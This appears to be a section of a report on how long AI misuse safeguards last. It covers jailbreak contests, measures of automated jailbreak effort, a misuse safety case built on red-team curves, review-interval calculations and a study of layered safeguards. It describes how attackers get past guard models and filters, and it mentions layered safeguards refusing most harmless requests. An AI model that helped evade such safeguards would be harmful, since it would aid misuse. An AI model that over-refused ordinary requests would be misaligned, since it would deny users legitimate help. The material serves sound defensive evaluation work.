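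Hours of effort are not all equal either. Participants in the prototype test spent an average of about 26 hours each, so a method that takes one person 200 hours to develop might never have appeared. The hazard rate can also rise as attackers learn. In the demo, all four people who got through every question did so in the last two of the seven days. If success had been equally likely on each day, the chance of this would have been 0.7%. Learning is one explanation, but participants may also have worked harder after Anthropic announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day.

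For automated attacks, the number of strategies tried can be a better measure than hours. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) plots the share of tests in which an attacker has found a jailbreak after each strategy, then summarizes the curve by the area under it. Suppose attackers eventually succeed in 60% of tests against each of two AI agents, but all the successes come on the first of five strategies for the first agent and on the fifth for the second. Adding up the share after each strategy gives 3.0 for the first agent and 0.6 for the second. The second agent's total is lower because it takes much more work to break.

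### CAPTCHAs and spam filters

Older safeguards have longer records. Luis von Ahn and colleagues formally described CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs, in a 2003 paper. That year, Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik wrote a program that solved 92% of the puzzles in EZ-Gimpy, a CAPTCHA that Yahoo used. Websites switched to more distorted text, and the approach survived for another decade. In 2014, Google reported that its software could read the hardest distorted text in its own CAPTCHA service with 99.8% accuracy. In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich reported that a program could get past the service's picture puzzles every time.

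When programs first broke CAPTCHAs, designers could stop them with harder puzzles. But harder puzzles also shut out more people, and once machines could read distorted text as well as people could, no level of difficulty separated the two. Detectors of AI-made content face a similar danger if generators come to write or draw exactly as people do. Jailbreak filters are less exposed to this danger because they do not depend on a task that machines do badly, and better AI can improve the filter as well as the attack.

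Spam filters have lasted much longer against spammers who constantly adapt. In 2015, Google said that spam made up less than 0.1% of the mail in an average Gmail inbox. Email providers maintain their filters by retraining them on new messages, including those users mark as spam. An AI-text detector rarely gets such feedback, because a teacher or editor usually cannot tell which essays it missed. A jailbreak filter can learn from attacks in a company's logs, but a single miss may do far more damage than an unwanted advertisement. The record of spam filters is therefore good evidence that upkeep can keep a detector useful on average, but the evidence that upkeep can prevent rare disasters is weak.

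### How long software flaws stay secret

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied the lifetimes of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are software flaws with no public fix. RAND, which published the study, had obtained private records from 2002 to 2016 of 207 exploits, programs that use such flaws. For 127 of them, Ablon and Bogart estimated the time from a flaw's private discovery until someone else found and disclosed it. They treated flaws that were still secret as censored, meaning that their lifetimes were known only to be longer than the time observed.

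The average lifetime was 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8, and the median was 5.1 years. A quarter of the flaws became public within about 18 months, and another quarter stayed secret for more than 9.5 years. A roughly constant hazard rate fitted the data. The researchers found no statistically significant predictors of a long or short life among features such as the type of flaw or whether the software's code was public, possibly because too few of the flaws had become public.

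Even with 14 years of records, estimates of how quickly secret software flaws become public depend on the counting method. If flaws stay secret for 6.9 years on average and the hazard rate is constant, about 13% become public each year. Yet Ablon and Bogart also report that outsiders found a median of only 5.7% of a stockpile per year. That median comes from very uneven years and a wider set of flaws, including some whose status was uncertain. A forecaster who applied either figure to jailbreaks without checking its definition could be wrong by a factor of two, even before considering how jailbreaks differ from software flaws.

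An exploit runs on the victim's computer, where the software's maker may never see it, whereas a jailbreak of a hosted chatbot passes through the company's servers. Jailbreaks should therefore stay secret for less time than exploits. The data also end in March 2016, long before AI models could search for software flaws, so those flaws may have shorter lives today.

A safeguard can be broken for years before its owner finds out. The study also describes 13 "immortal" flaws in products that their makers no longer updated. A jailbreak for a released open-weight model is similar.

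### A safety case that allows for failure

No test can guarantee that a safeguard will last long, so a company can instead argue that it would notice a break and respond before much harm occurred. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out such an argument for a hypothetical AI assistant. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. This one concerns a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

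Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what a malicious user would need to ask. Red-team members then try to get answers, and the company plots how many requests each member has gotten answered against the time spent evading the safeguards. Partly useful answers earn partial credit. When the system would have banned a member's account, it notifies the member and adds the estimated time needed to get a new account. It leaves the account active because a ban would interrupt the search for weaknesses.

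A mathematical model then turns these curves into an estimate of risk. Suppose a plot requires answers to 100 requests, and a novice with an unguarded assistant would make five a day and finish in 20 days. If evading the safeguards for 100 requests takes another 40 days, according to the red team's curve, the novice would need 60 days. Suppose also that 20 people a year make an attempt, that 30% of them would persist for 20 days but only 5% for 60, and that one in ten of those who persist succeeds. The safeguards then cut the expected number of successes from 0.6 a year to 0.1. The full model uses continuous curves, multiplies the result by the expected damage, and subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant.

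The company must keep this risk below its threshold for at least the next month, even if the safeguards suddenly stop working. Clymer and colleagues simulated that case by making a universal jailbreak available partway through a deployment. People who had already begun an attempt kept their progress and then advanced as fast as they would with an unguarded assistant. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to cross the threshold. A company that could patch the safeguards or restrict access within one month would therefore have two months to discover the problem.

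Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the one-month grace period is arbitrary and describe the model's inputs as highly uncertain. The simulation also assumes that a jailbreak does not change how many people make an attempt. That seems optimistic, because a jailbreak that spreads on social media could attract people who would otherwise never have tried. The argument is most useful for showing which estimates matter. A company could rerun the simulation with two or three times as many attempts to see how much of the three months remained.

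### Calculating a review interval

In the worst case, a bypass appears just after a review and nobody notices it until the next one. The operator can prevent harm only if

review interval + response time < time attackers need to cause harm.

Suppose attackers need 60 days after getting a working bypass, and the company needs 21 days to repair the filter. Reviews must then be less than 39 days apart.

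| Time between reviews | Longest time until repair | Bypasses that last long enough for harm |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 35 days | None |
| 30 days | 51 days | None |
| 60 days | 81 days | 35% |
| 90 days | 111 days | 57% |

*Assumes that a bypass is equally likely to appear on any day, that attackers start using it at once, and that the next review always finds it.*

The last assumption is optimistic. A review might miss the bypass, so the operator may want time for a second one, which in this example means reviewing at least every 19 days. A faster response would allow longer intervals between reviews, up to 58 days if the company could suspend access within one day and repair the filter afterwards.

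The estimated time to cause harm should be short but plausible, because some attackers are much faster than average. In Ablon and Bogart's data, developers took a median of 22 days to turn a software flaw into a working exploit, but they finished almost a third of the exploits within a week. An attacker who has already done most of the other work also needs less time once a jailbreak appears. If one answer is enough to cause serious harm within hours, no realistic review schedule will help. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast threats as an open problem.

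Estimating response times takes as much care as estimating lifetimes. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) measures how long flaws in the Linux operating system last before developers fix them, and treats unfixed flaws as censored. A company that averaged only the jailbreaks it had already fixed would leave out those that take longest to fix and underestimate its response time. Anthropic took less than three weeks to bring Claude Fable 5 back after its suspension, but one repair is too little evidence to promise that the next will be as quick.

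### Few failures and hidden ones

Most safeguards have failed too rarely for anyone to fit a reliable lifetime curve. In the example of five filters, three failures in 4,000 hours gave an average life of 1,330 hours, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 460 to 6,500 hours. Even this wide interval assumes a constant hazard rate, which three failures are too few to confirm. Clymer and colleagues' curves make better use of a small test because they include every request that a red team fulfils, even those from attacks that never become universal jailbreaks.

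Hidden breaks are a more serious problem because they make a weak safeguard look strong. If an operator learns of only a share *d* of all breaks, a clean record of *N* hours puts the true rate below about 3/(*dN*). For 3,000 clean hours and a one-in-five chance of learning about each break, the limit is one break per 200 hours, compared with one per 1,000 if the operator learned of every break. In a paid test, *d* should be high because participants must report a jailbreak to collect the prize. In ordinary use it may be very low, and nobody has a good way to measure it. Clymer and colleagues suggest that companies buy jailbreaks on black markets if the price falls to what a novice could afford. These purchases would reveal some of the hidden breaks.

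Reviews and rewards don't help much once people have downloaded an open-weight model or a watermarked picture, so the safeguard has to last as long as the model or picture matters. A watermark with a 10% chance of failing each year has only a 35% chance of lasting ten years. For an open-weight model, the main review has to come before release, and it should assume that someone will remove the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues also mention making society more resilient, for example by using AI to find and fix weaknesses in important software before attackers do, but their safety case does not cover this approach.

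### Layers that fail together

Companies often combine several safeguards, hoping that one will catch what another misses. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. But if they miss the same attacks, 10% still get through, the same as with one filter.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested this in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* with seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model. They used an automated attack to seek harmful answers to 100 requests, in three independent runs. Without any safeguard, the attack succeeded 74% of the time. The strongest safeguard, a separate classifier called a guard model, cut this to 3%, while most of the others made almost no difference.

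Because the guard model stopped nearly everything, the researchers also tested the other six safeguards without it. Attacks on each of the six separately succeeded between 65% and 75% of the time, and the attack on all six together succeeded on 57% of requests. Multiplying the separate rates predicts only about 14%, which is far too low because some requests are easy for an attacker whatever the safeguard. Counting the requests on which all six had failed separately gave a better prediction of 47%.

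The layers clearly did not fail independently, but the study does not establish that they share a weakness. Much of the overlap in failures came from differences in how hard the requests were. Two runs of the same attack against the unprotected model also tended to succeed on the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards had a correlation clearly above that.

The guard model's result also depended on the attacker. A second attack used a language model to rewrite its own prompts and had about one-thirtieth as many tries as the first. It got past the guard model 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the first attack, but it did worse against every other safeguard. A lifetime estimated from one kind of attack could therefore be much too long for another.

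Adding layers also increased refusals of harmless requests. In one test, the full set of seven safeguards refused 83% of these requests, more than the 60% expected from their separate refusal rates. These figures may not apply to the best commercial systems, since the study used small, older models and single-message attacks. But they are a good reason to test the complete system rather than calculate its lifetime from the lifetimes of its parts.

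### Calendar reviews and event triggers

A fixed review date is simple to enforce but can leave a known danger untested for months. The models in Nakajima and Mizuno's study came out about every seven weeks. A journal that tested its detector every three months would take 45 days on average to discover a failure that began on a release day. Testing each important model when it comes out would remove most of that delay. An operator with too many models to test could start with those whose vocabulary differs most from earlier ones.

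Different events call for different checks:

| Event | Check to run | What the event may not reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A developer releases a new generator | Test the detector on fresh samples | Privately modified models |
| A tester or user reports a bypass | Reproduce it, try variations and search past traffic | Bypasses that attackers keep secret |
| Someone publishes a new attack or removal tool | Run it against the complete system | Tools sold privately |
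| Attack effort since the last test passes a set limit | Repeat the red-team test | A few very skilled attackers |
| A safeguard or its threshold changes | Repeat tests of both misses and false alarms | Changes in what users submit |

Event triggers work only if somebody notices the event, and they are poorly suited to slow changes, such as a drift in human writing that raises a detector's false positive rate. An operator therefore also needs a fixed review date, to limit how long a problem can last when no trigger goes off. The EU's code of practice sets no such limit for watermarks. For a jailbreak filter, the time attackers need to cause harm sets the longest safe interval between reviews. For a text detector, the limit could come from how many wrong decisions an institution is willing to make before it discovers a failure.

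A review also has to lead to action, so a company can decide before release which results would require a patch, which would require it to restrict access, and who can order either step. Clymer and colleagues recommend practising the response in advance. A drill would check whether the response time in the calculation is realistic. If a repair that should take three weeks takes six, and attackers need 60 days to cause harm, the longest safe gap between reviews falls from about 39 days to about 18.
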